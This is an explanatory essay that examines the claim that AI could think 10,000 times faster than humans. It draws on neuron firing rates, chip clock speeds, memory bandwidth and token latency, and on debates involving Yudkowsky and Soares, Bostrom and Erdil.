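# How much faster than humans could AI think? The 10,000-fold claim and the limits set by communication delay

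## What it means to say that an AI thinks faster

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have claimed that it will think far faster than people, and a well-known version of the claim puts the factor at 10,000. At that rate, an AI would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes. Its speed would affect how much time people had to notice and respond to what it did. But the claim leaves open which task the AI would do 10,000 times faster, and a computer's lead over a person can be very different for one step of arithmetic, a page of text and a whole research project.

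A speed-up factor only makes sense for a stated task. It is the time a human needs to do the thinking divided by the time the AI needs. If a lawyer takes ten hours to find the weak clause in a contract and a machine finds it in 3.6 seconds, the factor for that task is 10,000. The two results must be equally good, since producing a worse answer is an easier task. The 10,000-fold claim is about speed, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished from quality in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, his "speed superintelligence" does what a human does, but faster, while a "quality superintelligence" does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

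### One fast worker or a thousand ordinary ones

Suppose one company runs a thousand copies of an AI, each writing at the pace of a human author, and another runs a single copy that writes a thousand times faster. Both produce the same number of words per day, so they have the same throughput, which is the total work done per second across all parallel streams. But the single copy has a thousand times the serial speed, which is how fast a system gets through steps that each depend on the result of the one before.

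Whether that difference matters depends on the job. If 1,000 hours of human work consists of a thousand unrelated letters that each take an hour to write, both companies finish in an hour. If it is a proof in which each hour of reasoning builds on the result of the last, the fast copy still finishes in an hour, but the thousand copies need 1,000 hours, or almost six weeks, because only one of them can work at a time.

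Most real work includes some parts that can be done in parallel and others that must be done in order, and even a modest serial part greatly limits the speed-up. If the copies can share 900 of the 1,000 hours but must do the other 100 in order, they need just under 101 hours. That is a speed-up factor of about ten, and even a million copies could not exceed ten.

*Superintelligence 5* uses the more everyday example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. The post argues that a fast system can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, because a group must split the task and spend effort on communication. Groups do bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but the post replies that one fast system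 could try the different approaches in turn. This seems right as long as the system has the knowledge to do so. The post also notes that companies and governments move slowly compared with the people in them. A shop assistant can react to a theft within seconds, but the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures that put the assistant there.

### How a language model produces text

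The serial speed of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, is fairly easy to define because they write text one token at a time. A token is often a word or part of one. To produce each token, the model makes a forward pass, which is one run through all the layers of its neural network. Each layer is a large block of arithmetic that needs the output of the layer before it. Large models have dozens of layers, and some have more than a hundred. The pass produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

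Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, sets out the dependence formally. The model treats the probability of a text of n tokens as a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, so the pass for token 500 cannot start until token 499 exists. An answer of n tokens therefore takes n passes in a row, and Jin notes that the waiting time grows with the length of the answer no matter how much parallel hardware is available. For a model with 100 layers, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 100,000 stages. A chip does a vast number of multiplications in parallel within each stage, but it has to run the stages in order.

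According to *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on faster communication between chips, a model processes all the tokens of a user's prompt in parallel, then produces its output one token at a time. Engineers therefore measure the time to the first token separately from the time per output token. The time per output token is probably their closest measure of how fast a language model thinks, because a model reasons at length by generating text. Jin writes that reasoning models routinely generate tens of thousands of tokens on hard problems. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reports that services for interactive use aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token. At 50 milliseconds, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take about 17 minutes; at 5 milliseconds, they would take 100 seconds.

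Speculative decoding is one way to reduce the delay from generating tokens one at a time. A small, fast model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in a single forward pass. The software keeps the tokens before the first one that fails, replaces that one and repeats the process. The text still follows the large model's probabilities exactly, and the time saved depends on how many predicted tokens pass the check.

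Jin trained models to mark the parts of an answer that do not depend on each other, so that the software could generate those parts at the same time. On AlpacaEval, a standard set of test instructions, this made answers 1.21 to 1.93 times faster on average, and the change in quality ranged from a gain of 2.2% to a loss of 7.1%. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill in several per pass, but they tend to produce worse answers than ordinary models unless they take many passes.

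Serial speed can be far below throughput even on a single chip. *Human-Less LLM Serving* calculates both for a small model, with 7 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), running on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. For each token, the chip has to fetch all 14 gigabytes of weights from its memory. At 2,039 gigabytes a second, this takes about 7 milliseconds, which limits a single conversation to about 145 tokens a second. The chip's arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000 tokens a second, about seventy times as many. Both figures are calculated upper limits for one chip and one small model. Operators get closer to the higher figure by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them. *SiFAR* describes batching as a trade of latency for total throughput. The number of tokens a data centre produces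 per second is therefore a poor guide to how fast any one stream of thought moves.

### Latency and bandwidth

The time the A100 spends fetching weights depends on bandwidth, which is how much data can move per second once the transfer has begun. Latency is the delay between starting an operation or sending a message and getting the result. A connection can have high bandwidth but long latency, or the reverse. For example, a cargo plane carrying 10,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each on a ten-hour flight moves more than 5 terabytes per second, far more than a telephone line, but nothing arrives for ten hours.

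The plane is the better choice for sending an archive, but it is impractical for a game of twenty questions, in which each question depends on the last answer. The game would take twenty round trips of twenty hours each, almost 17 days in all, and a bigger plane would not shorten it. Over the telephone, the same game takes a few minutes, most of which the players spend thinking.

Large models need high bandwidth because their weights are a large amount of data to move. They also need low latency, because several chips usually share the work of each layer and have to combine their partial results before any of them can continue. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Kozyrakis, 2025), a study from NVIDIA's research arm, concludes that the delay in these exchanges has to be around one microsecond (a millionth of a second). If it is much longer, high memory bandwidth is of little use.

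### The speeds of neurons, chips and light

Arguments about how fast machines could think usually start from the speed of the parts, and these are the figures that matter most.

| Quantity | Speed | The same figure as a time |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing, usual figure for fast cells | 100 to 200 spikes per second | 5 to 10 milliseconds per spike |
| Neuron firing, approximate ceiling | 1,000 spikes per second | 1 millisecond per spike |
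| Signal along an axon (nerve fibre), fastest | about 120 metres per second | 8 milliseconds per metre |
| Chip clock | 1 to 3 billion cycles per second | 0.3 to 1 nanosecond per cycle |
| Light in a vacuum | 3×10⁸ metres per second | 3.3 nanoseconds per metre |
| Light in glass fibre | about 2×10⁸ metres per second | 5 nanoseconds per metre |

The usual figures for how fast neurons fire are round numbers that simplify the biology. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay, says that synapses (the junctions between neurons) typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. Bostrom puts the peak rate for neurons at about 200 times a second, in a passage from his book that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints.

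Some neurons can fire more than 200 times a second in the laboratory. In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) recorded from 92 cells in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients, most of whom had epilepsy. They increased the injected current until the spikes began to fail. The cells reached an average maximum of 338 spikes a second over half a second, or 453 a second when calculated from the shortest gap between two spikes. But 200 is still a fair round number for a fast neuron, since Wang and colleagues chose a specialised type of cell and drove it to its limit.

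Two pieces of evidence support the ceiling of about 1,000. *Presynaptic ATP Decreases During Physiological‐Like Activity in Neurons Tuned for High‐Frequency Transmission* cites recordings from mice and cats in which certain fibres leading into the cerebellum fired up to 1,000 times a second. *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that a neuron needs about a millisecond to reset after a spike.

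The axon figure needs a larger caveat, because 120 metres per second is a speed for nerves in the body. *Clarifying Proprioceptive Training*, a review of research on the sense of body position, gives 70 to 120 metres per second for the fibres that carry signals from the muscles, and calls this the highest conduction speed in the human body. *Advances in Screening, Early Diagnosis and Accurate Staging of Diabetic Neuropathy* gives the same range, and 0.6 to 2 metres per second for the slowest fibres, which carry pain and warmth.

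Signals inside the brain travel more slowly than the headline figure of 120 metres per second. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, an electron-microscope study of three human brains and a macaque's, cites speeds of up to 27 metres per second for cortical axons in monkeys, and less than 1 metre per second for axons that lack the insulating sheath called myelin. A signal would have to travel at 30 metres per second to cross the longest fibres in the human brain, which are about 15 centimetres long, in 5 milliseconds. The thickest human axons may reach that speed, according to the study. Comparing 120 metres per second with the speed of light therefore understates how much slower the brain's signals are.

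The essay on clock speeds puts a current graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models, at around 1 billion cycles a second, and Bostrom puts an ordinary microprocessor at about 2 billion. *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways* says a single transistor can switch 800 billion times a second, but no chip's clock runs that fast, because in each cycle a signal has to pass through a series of transistors and the wires between them.

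Bostrom's two figures differ by a factor of ten million. He concludes from the brain's figure that anything the brain does in under a second cannot involve much more than a hundred sequential steps, so it must do an enormous number of things at once. In the terms used above, the brain has high throughput and low serial speed. The 10,000-fold argument depends on how many chip cycles it takes to do the work of one spike, which the table does not give.

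### What physics allows, what designs could reach and what people have measured

Two people can disagree about how fast AI could think while one is talking about the limits set by physics and the other about a product on sale. Under the laws of physics, a message cannot cross a metre in less than 3.3 nanoseconds, whatever carries it. That limit will hold for every future machine, but it is not evidence that anyone knows how to build one that comes close to it.

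A design study calculates what a system could do if it were built from parts that exist or that engineers know how to make. Kozyrakis's design study models systems with today's memory chips and with more advanced stacked memory, and finds that hardware could "easily" deliver more than 2,000 tokens a second to a single user. Exceeding 10,000 tokens a second would take smaller models, shorter contexts (the text that a model has to take into account) or better algorithms. The 10,000 figure is unrelated to the 10,000-fold claim, because it measures tokens per second, not speed relative to a person. A design study doesn't require anyone to have built the system, so its results are only as reliable as its assumptions about the parts.

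A measurement comes from timing a running system. Jin's speed-ups of 1.21 to 1.93 were measured on real models answering test questions, and they hold for those models and questions. Of the three kinds of evidence, measurements are the strongest about present speeds but the weakest about future ones, because a faster chip or a better method can overtake them within months, while the speed of light stays the same.

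## Where the 10,000-fold figure comes from and whether the argument holds

The best-known derivation of the figure needs only three numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, give it in the first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A transistor can switch on and off billions of times a second, while even an unusually fast neuron spikes only about a hundred times. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike. If a transistor switches a billion times a second, the sum is:

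10⁹ switches per second ÷ 1,000 switches per spike ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000

Reasonable changes to the first and last numbers make little difference. Bostrom's figures of 2 billion cycles and 200 spikes a second give 10,000 again, and the average maximum of 338 spikes a second that Wang and colleagues recorded gives about 3,000. The middle number matters more, because nobody has measured it. If a spike took 100,000 switches in a row, the factor would fall to 100, and at 10 million the machine would be no faster than the brain.

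### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the middle number on the page *How smart could a superintelligence get?* in their online supplement. They start from a crude model in which each neuron is either firing or not. Engineers could store the current firing pattern in transistors and build fixed circuits that turn each pattern into the next. This device would run at transistor speed, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it probably couldn't do what a brain does, because real spikes vary in strength and in how fast they rise and fall, and fixed circuits couldn't learn.

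Yudkowsky and Soares therefore allow for the possibility that representing one neuron's state takes hundreds of transistors, and that those transistors must change 1,000 times in series for every spike, as if the spike met 999 interactions along its path and each one altered the effect of the next. Even under these assumptions, which they call "very generous", the machine would still be 10,000 times faster.

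The 1,000 is a count of steps in a row, or serial depth, not of transistors. The number of transistors could be far larger without slowing anything down, provided they work side by side. Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction years earlier. *New report*, which announced his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, lists a section on how the returns to "serial causal depth" differ from the returns to parallelism. The supplement also states that the comparison does not predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would need. The comparison uses modern transistors as a lower bound on what is physically possible.

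The allowance covers only the information that a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap and say that scientists have no agreed figure for it. They would be surprised if the computation needed well over a thousand switches in series, because biology tends to do things in parallel. This reasoning is plausible, but it isn't an estimate of how many switches are needed.

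*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, makes a stronger claim. It sums up the first chapter as arguing that a superintelligence running on today's computers "would likely" outpace human thought by a factor of 10,000 or more. This is a forecast about machines, so it needs more support than an argument about what transistors permit. McLauchlan (2025) went further still in *Book of the Day*, a review for the *New Zealand Listener*, and wrote that machines already think so fast that a week for us is a century for them. This implies a factor of about 5,200 for the systems of 2025, which the book's arithmetic does not establish.

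### Earlier versions of the claim

The number 10,000 was in circulation long before 2025. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a whole brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the original does. The blogger Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reprints the passage. At 10,000 times normal speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup descend for several hours. (The hours are an exaggeration. A cup takes a little under half a second to fall one metre, which comes to about 75 minutes at that speed.)

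In this passage, Bostrom asked the reader to suppose the factor and did not derive it. He also considered a factor of a million, at which the emulation would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

Million-fold claims usually come from comparing parts directly, without allowing for how much work each part does. A signal travels at about 200 million metres per second in a computer and about 100 in a fast nerve. Some writers have concluded from this that an emulated brain could run two million times faster than a real one, which assumes that signals travel equally far in both. Clock speeds give even larger ratios. According to a comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Yudkowsky compared processors at a billion cycles a second with brains at 1 to 100 in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He said that the only barrier was that the processors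 were running "spreadsheet algorithms" instead of the brain's. The 2025 version is more cautious, since its allowance of 1,000 reduces a ratio of ten million to 10,000.

James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, reached the same number differently. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in *James Lovelock at 100*, that artificial minds could in theory think a million times faster than people but that the practical difference was about 10,000. He told Discover that people think 10,000 times faster than plants, and that future "cyborgs" would compare to us as we do to plants. Penguin Random House's description of his book *Novacene* says without qualification that the new beings will think 10,000 times faster than we do. An analogy with plants isn't evidence about computers, so Lovelock's figure doesn't strengthen the case for Yudkowsky and Soares's.

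### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil had criticized the clock-speed comparison more than a year before the book came out, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a January 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that a chip does nothing useful in a single clock cycle. His example was the A100, whose clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second. Reading from or writing to the L1 cache, the chip's nearest store of data, takes about 30 cycles, and the larger L2 cache takes 200 to 350. The software also needs time to set up each operation.

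Together, these delays mean that the A100 needs at least about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 clock cycles, to do any matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a layer. The shortest multiplications leave most of the chip idle, and one large enough to get close to the A100's advertised rate of arithmetic takes about 100 microseconds.

Erdil then counted how many of these a language model has to do in order. He took a typical model to have about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications in sequence:

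100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

He counted only two per layer because the attention step, which relates the tokens of a text to each other, can run at the same time as the rest of the layer. He noted that 50 tokens a second is fairly close to human reading speed. Batching raises the chip's total output but not this figure.

Erdil's second argument was about throughput. He cited an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as NVIDIA's H100, the successor to the A100. At the time, a forward pass of a leading model took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations, so computing at the brain's estimated rate could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that the models of the day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that total computation was a better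 measure than clock speed.

The hardware analysis is sound for the chips it describes, but the throughput argument is weaker. A brain cannot write 1,000 words a second because its total capacity is spread over billions of slow parts. One person who replied to Erdil also pointed out that the two totals measure different things. A chip's data sheet gives the number of operations per second available to a user, while the figure for a brain is an estimate of its internal activity. Another method might produce the same thoughts with much less arithmetic.

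The same person fairly noted that Erdil's main point also applies to brains, because a neuron's firing interval of 10 milliseconds or more is not how long any useful piece of thinking takes. So neither the neuron's firing rate nor the chip's clock rate gives a speed of thought by itself. The time a thought takes is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps, and nobody knows that number for the brain.

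### Today's chips and the limit

Erdil's 20 milliseconds rests partly on an economic assumption, that the operator wants to keep the chip busy. At his minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second. A large model could not reach that speed on one A100, because fetching the weights takes much longer, but the calculation shows how much of the delay comes from using the chip economically. According to Kozyrakis's design study, future hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens a second, which is 40 times the rate implied by Erdil's 20 milliseconds.

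*llms can be faster*, a note on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, makes the broader reply that the speed of a chatbot is a poor guide to how fast a human-level AI could be. No law of nature limits thought to human speed, and circuits switch vastly faster than neurons. The note recommends looking at demonstrations on specialised low-latency chips, from companies such as Groq, for a sense of what very fast intelligence would be like.

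A commenter on Erdil's post points out that multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes only on the order of log N sequential steps. Specialised hardware with a separate circuit for every product could form all the products at once, then repeatedly add the results in pairs. For a layer 16,384 numbers wide, this takes one round of multiplication and 14 rounds of addition, so Erdil's 200 matrix multiplications become 3,000 sequential steps. If each step takes eight clock cycles on a 1.41-gigahertz chip, the whole pass takes 17 microseconds, less than a thousandth of his 20 milliseconds. This estimate counts only the arithmetic and ignores the time signals take to travel along the wires between circuits.

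An engineer who works on chips for running AI models made a similar case in the same discussion and estimated how much silicon such speed would require. He imagined a machine with one multiplying unit for each of the 175 billion weights he attributed to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. By his count, an H100 has about 564,000 such units, so the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. At the H100's clock speed of 1.755 gigahertz, it would be one to two million times faster than a brain whose "clock" ran at one or two kilohertz.

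The engineer's more detailed calculation gives a smaller factor. A person reacts to an event in about 300 milliseconds. He subtracted the time that signals spend in the nerves, which left 187 milliseconds, enough for 187 layers of neurons at one layer per millisecond. A machine a million times faster would have one nanosecond per layer. He allowed ten clock cycles per layer, so the machine would need a 10-gigahertz clock, more than five times as fast as the H100's. At the H100's clock speed, his method gives a factor of about 175,000.

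That is still well above 10,000, but the engineer did not expect anyone to build the machine, because the same silicon earns more when many users share it at lower speeds. Erdil replied that a single chip with enough units for a brain would be on the order of a kilometre across, too wide for a signal to cross in one cycle.

### What counts as an operation

When the book appeared, the argument started again among its readers online, this time over the phrase "1,000 transistor operations". One critic thought the real number was probably well over 1,000 and did not rule out billions. A neuron has about 1,000 synapses, so even one arithmetic operation per synapse means 1,000 operations per spike, and each of those uses many transistors.

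Defenders of the passage answered that this figure included all the operations, while the book's 1,000 refers only to those that must happen in sequence. For example, a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 20,000 transistors (5,000 logic gates with four transistors each), but it can produce its answer in around eight clock cycles.

Both sides can be right, because a computation can involve the critic's huge number of switching events and still have a serial depth of less than 1,000. For example, a neuron with 1,000 synapses could be simulated with a separate multiplying circuit for each synapse, which would require 20 million transistors in total. The circuits all work at once, so the products are ready after eight cycles. Adding the 1,000 products in pairs takes ten more rounds of eight cycles each, for a total of 88 cycles.

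The example also shows roughly how much hardware the speed would require. At 20 million transistors per neuron, the brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ transistors, as many as in more than 20 million H100s. Existing chips avoid needing so many by reusing the same multiplying circuits for different weights, but this means they do calculations one after another that could be done in parallel.

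Part of the disagreement was over what "modern hardware" means. Some defenders took it to mean modern transistors, arranged in whatever way suits the task, while critics took it to mean the AI chips that companies sell, running existing models. Erdil's figures show that the claim is wrong by a wide margin on the critics' reading. Yudkowsky and Soares are partly to blame for the confusion, since they write of "computing hardware that already exists in 2025", when the transistors existed but no machine had them wired up as the argument requires.

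People also disagree about how much of a neuron's complexity matters. *It's possible much of that supposed additional complexity isn't useful*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares neurons with transistors. Engineers treat a transistor as a switch that is on or off, although describing its physics accurately takes three equations with 22 parameters. The comment cites research in which dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, do little more than combine signals with simple ANDs and ORs. If that is roughly right, 1,000 steps in series is plenty. Another reader suggested that the right counterpart of a transistor operation is a protein binding to another molecule, which would make a spike a much longer process. The first view seems more likely for the kind of thinking at issue, because a machine only has to reproduce the result of the neuron's chemistry, but one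 suggestive study of dendrites does not settle the question.

### The 7,000-neuron example

One critic tried to test the claim on a real chip, using the example of a cluster of 7,000 neurons, each connected to every other. One round of firing takes the neurons about 10 milliseconds, and the critic approximated it as the multiplication of two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices. That multiplication requires about 7 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, which take an H100 around a millisecond. This is roughly a million clock cycles, compared with the book's limit of 1,000.

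Another reader spotted the critic's mistake. The connections do form a 7,000-by-7,000 matrix, but the neurons' current activity is a vector, a list of 7,000 numbers. One round of firing multiplies the matrix by that vector, which takes 49 million multiplications and about as many additions. The total is about 10⁸ operations, 7,000 times fewer than the critic counted.

The time does not fall by the same factor. At the critic's rate, an H100 would finish the arithmetic in about 0.14 microseconds, but it first has to fetch 49 million weights from memory, which is 98 megabytes at two bytes each. The H100's memory delivers about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so the fetch takes 29 microseconds, about 200 times as long as the arithmetic. The table compares these results with those for a machine that has a separate multiplying circuit for every connection.

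| How the machine does one round of firing | Time | Speed relative to the neurons (10 milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, matrix by matrix, as the critic counted | about 1 millisecond | 10 times |
| H100, matrix by vector, weights fetched from memory | 29 microseconds | about 340 times |
| One circuit per connection, 1-gigahertz clock, wiring ignored | 0.11 microseconds | about 90,000 times |

The corrected figure for the H100 is about 50,000 cycles per round, so an actual chip still falls well short of the book's assumption. Its 340-fold lead over neurons also holds only while it simulates a single clump. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 800 of these clumps, or 5.7 million neurons. Reading all of that memory once takes 24 milliseconds, in which time biological neurons would have fired twice. A brain has 15,000 times as many neurons. To be faster than a brain, a machine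 of this kind would have to divide the neurons among many chips, so that each had little to read.

### The argument from power

Another defence of the 10,000-fold figure compares the power densities of chips and brains. A modern high-end processor gives off about 100 watts of heat per square centimetre. A commenter on Erdil's post assumed that the chip is one millimetre thick, which gives 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre. He put the brain at about 10 watts in 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. He argued that engineers usually use extra power to run the clock faster, so a machine that ran the brain's computation at a chip's power density should run it much faster.

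This comparison gives a ratio of 100,000 (1,000 divided by 0.01), but in the later debate about the book, a defender said it gave about 10,000 and took the agreement as a sign that both arguments were right. Even an exact match would mean little, because the result depends heavily on what one counts as the machine. The calculation compares a thin piece of bare silicon with a whole brain, including its wiring and blood supply. A cabinet of servers that draws 100 kilowatts and fills 1.5 cubic metres averages about 0.07 watts per cubic centimetre, only seven times the brain's figure.

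Power density also doesn't measure how much work the power does. By Erdil's figures, an H100 draws 700 watts to do about as much computation as a brain does with 20, so much of the difference in power density may be waste. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) makes the related point that comparing their wattage means little without also counting how much work each does with it.

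Critics of the power argument said the brain is slow because it has to run on about 20 watts, and the most efficient way to use that power is to spread it over a very large memory in which every part works slowly. The defender saw the same facts as a sign of untapped potential. He thought biology and evolution had forced the brain to run far below the speed that physics allows, while silicon was already close to its limits.

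These two positions agree on more than their authors suggested. If slowness saves energy, a fast machine will need more power, but it isn't limited to the power a human gets from food. A machine as efficient as the brain and 10,000 times faster would draw 200 kilowatts. At the H100's efficiency, it would draw 7 megawatts, which a large data centre can supply. Energy use therefore makes a 10,000-fold speed-up expensive but doesn't rule it out. However, 7 megawatts is the power draw of 10,000 H100s, which would all have to work on the same train of thought.

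### What the calculation leaves out

The most serious objection is that the book's argument ignores the time it takes to move information. Even a reader who thought the passage basically correct suspected that this might be a greater bottleneck than switching speed. He added that machines should be faster here too, because signals travel at more than half the speed of light in wires and at about 100 metres per second in nerves.

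AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, which compares brains and computers by how fast they pass messages around a network, gives reasons to take the complaint seriously. The brain devotes a substantial fraction of its mass to fibres that carry signals, which suggests that communication is very important to it. Communication between processors also takes a lot of resources, and AI Impacts thinks this could quite plausibly become a very large bottleneck as neural networks grow. The 7,000-neuron example already shows a mild form of the problem within a single chip, where the weights take 200 times longer to arrive than to use.

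The speed of the components still matters. One reader of Erdil's post described it as a budget, because a machine whose basic step is ten times faster than the brain's can use a method with ten times as many steps and finish at the same time. By that reasoning, the ten-million-fold difference in speed between transistors and neurons leaves a lot of room for inefficient methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a thousand steps per spike would use only a small part of it. But their calculation leaves out distance, so it gives the same 10,000-fold figure for a machine that fits inside a skull and one that fills a warehouse, although a signal takes hundreds of times longer to cross the warehouse.

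## Converting machine speed into human speed

Converting a model's tokens per second into a speed-up factor requires a human thinking speed in the same unit. People don't think in tokens, so writers have used several substitutes, and the choice of substitute can change the factor tenfold.

### Typing, reading and thinking

Typing is the slowest human speed used for comparison, so it gives AI the largest advantage. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil estimated that a person typing quickly writes perhaps one word a second, while a model producing 50 tokens a second writes about 20 words, making it 20 times faster. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how fast people process information, puts an advanced typist at 120 words a minute, or two a second, which would reduce the model's advantage to 10 times.

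Reading is faster because it doesn't require moving the fingers. Adults read about 240 words a minute, or one word every 250 milliseconds. But reading is taking in someone else's thoughts, so its counterpart in a language model is processing a prompt, not writing an answer.

The highest figure for human thinking speed, 10 words a second, comes from a chart in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. Dean (2025) uses the same rate in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, where he equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second. The chart's axis is in tokens per second, so readers could easily mistake the figure for 10 tokens a second.

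Dean uses 10 words a second as the human speed without deriving it. That is 600 words a minute, almost four times the 160 that Zheng and Meister cite as the recommended pace for a spoken presentation. Because the figure is generous to people, it gives a cautious estimate of the machine's lead.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's own estimate is that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They calculate the typist's rate as follows:

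2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A character of English carries only about one bit of information because the letters before it make it easy to guess. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

Finger speed does not seem to set the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. Specifying how a cube is scrambled takes 65 bits, and Zheng and Meister describe a record attempt in which the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits a second, and another who memorised binary digits for five minutes managed 4.9. Their closest example to pure thought is twenty questions. A player who thinks of something in a few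 seconds is choosing from about a million possibilities, or 20 bits, which comes to 10 bits a second or less.

The estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's table also lists rates of 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects.

It also measures only how quickly a person can choose between outcomes that matter to a task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on brain–computer interfaces, explains that pressing a different key counts as information but pressing the same key harder does not. The brain transmits far more information internally. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person's behaviour.

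People may also have a stream of plans or ideas that runs faster than anything they say or do. Jiang leaves its speed as an open empirical question, but doubts that it could be orders of magnitude faster than behaviour, because the brain's timing evolved to control a body. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore a reasonable measure of how fast people make decisions that show up in their work, but a poor one of how much computation a machine would need to replace them.

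A fair comparison has to count bits the same way for machines and humans. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by a team leader at the robot maker 1X, equates 10 bits a second with one token a second from a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. This treats every token as equally likely, a mistake Zheng and Meister warn against when they refuse to calculate bits from the number of keys on a keyboard. With a more typical vocabulary of 100,000, each token would count as 16.6 bits, and a model writing 50 tokens a second would appear 83 times faster than a person. If the model writes ordinary English and each token is a five-letter word, it produces 250 bits a second at one bit per letter, which is 25 times the human rate.

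### What a 10,000-fold speed-up requires

The table converts four machine speeds into speed-up factors. The second column compares them with the speed of Erdil's typist, and the third with Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second, or two words of English a second.

| Model's speed | Typing, 1 word per second | 10 bits per second | Reading, 4 words per second | Thinking, 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
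| 50 tokens per second | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 tokens per second | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 100 |
| 10,000 tokens per second | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 tokens per second | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |

The first three columns of factors count each token as a whole word, which overstates the machine's speed. Erdil's figures imply 2.5 tokens per word, which would make all of these factors 2.5 times smaller.

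If human thought runs at 10 tokens a second, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster has to produce 100,000 tokens a second, or one every 10 microseconds. Measured against human typing speed, one every 100 microseconds would be enough. If AI 2027 really means 10 words a second, and a word is 2.5 tokens, the machine has only 4 microseconds per token. Ten microseconds is a sensible target between these two, but very demanding for present hardware. By Erdil's figures, an A100 could complete two of its shortest matrix multiplications in that time, and his typical model needs 200 of them, one after another, for each token.

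Interactive services now aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, which is only one to two times human speed by the same measure and far below the target. Kozyrakis thought hardware could easily deliver 2,000 tokens a second, which would be 200 times human speed.

A chatbot can also produce tokens quickly but be slow to react. *Ultra Instinct* puts the wait for a large chatbot's first token at about 500 milliseconds, and the delay before a voice assistant replies at 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. People in conversation respond to each other five to ten times a second, and they decide where to look or put their hands about ten times a second. These chatbots were therefore slower than people to respond in conversation, even though they wrote faster once they started.

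### When the machine needs more tokens

The table assumes that one of the model's tokens achieves as much as one token of human thought. If it doesn't, the factor needs a correction:

speed-up factor = (model's tokens per second ÷ person's tokens per second) × (tokens the person needs ÷ tokens the model needs)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens a second, which the table counts as 100 times human speed. If it needs ten times as many tokens as a person to reach an equally good answer, it is only 10 times faster. To be 10,000 times faster, it would have to write a million tokens a second, or one per microsecond. A model that needs fewer tokens than a person gains speed in proportion to the ratio between the two. Nobody can count the tokens in a person's head, so in practice the only way to find this ratio is to time the model and the person on whole tasks.

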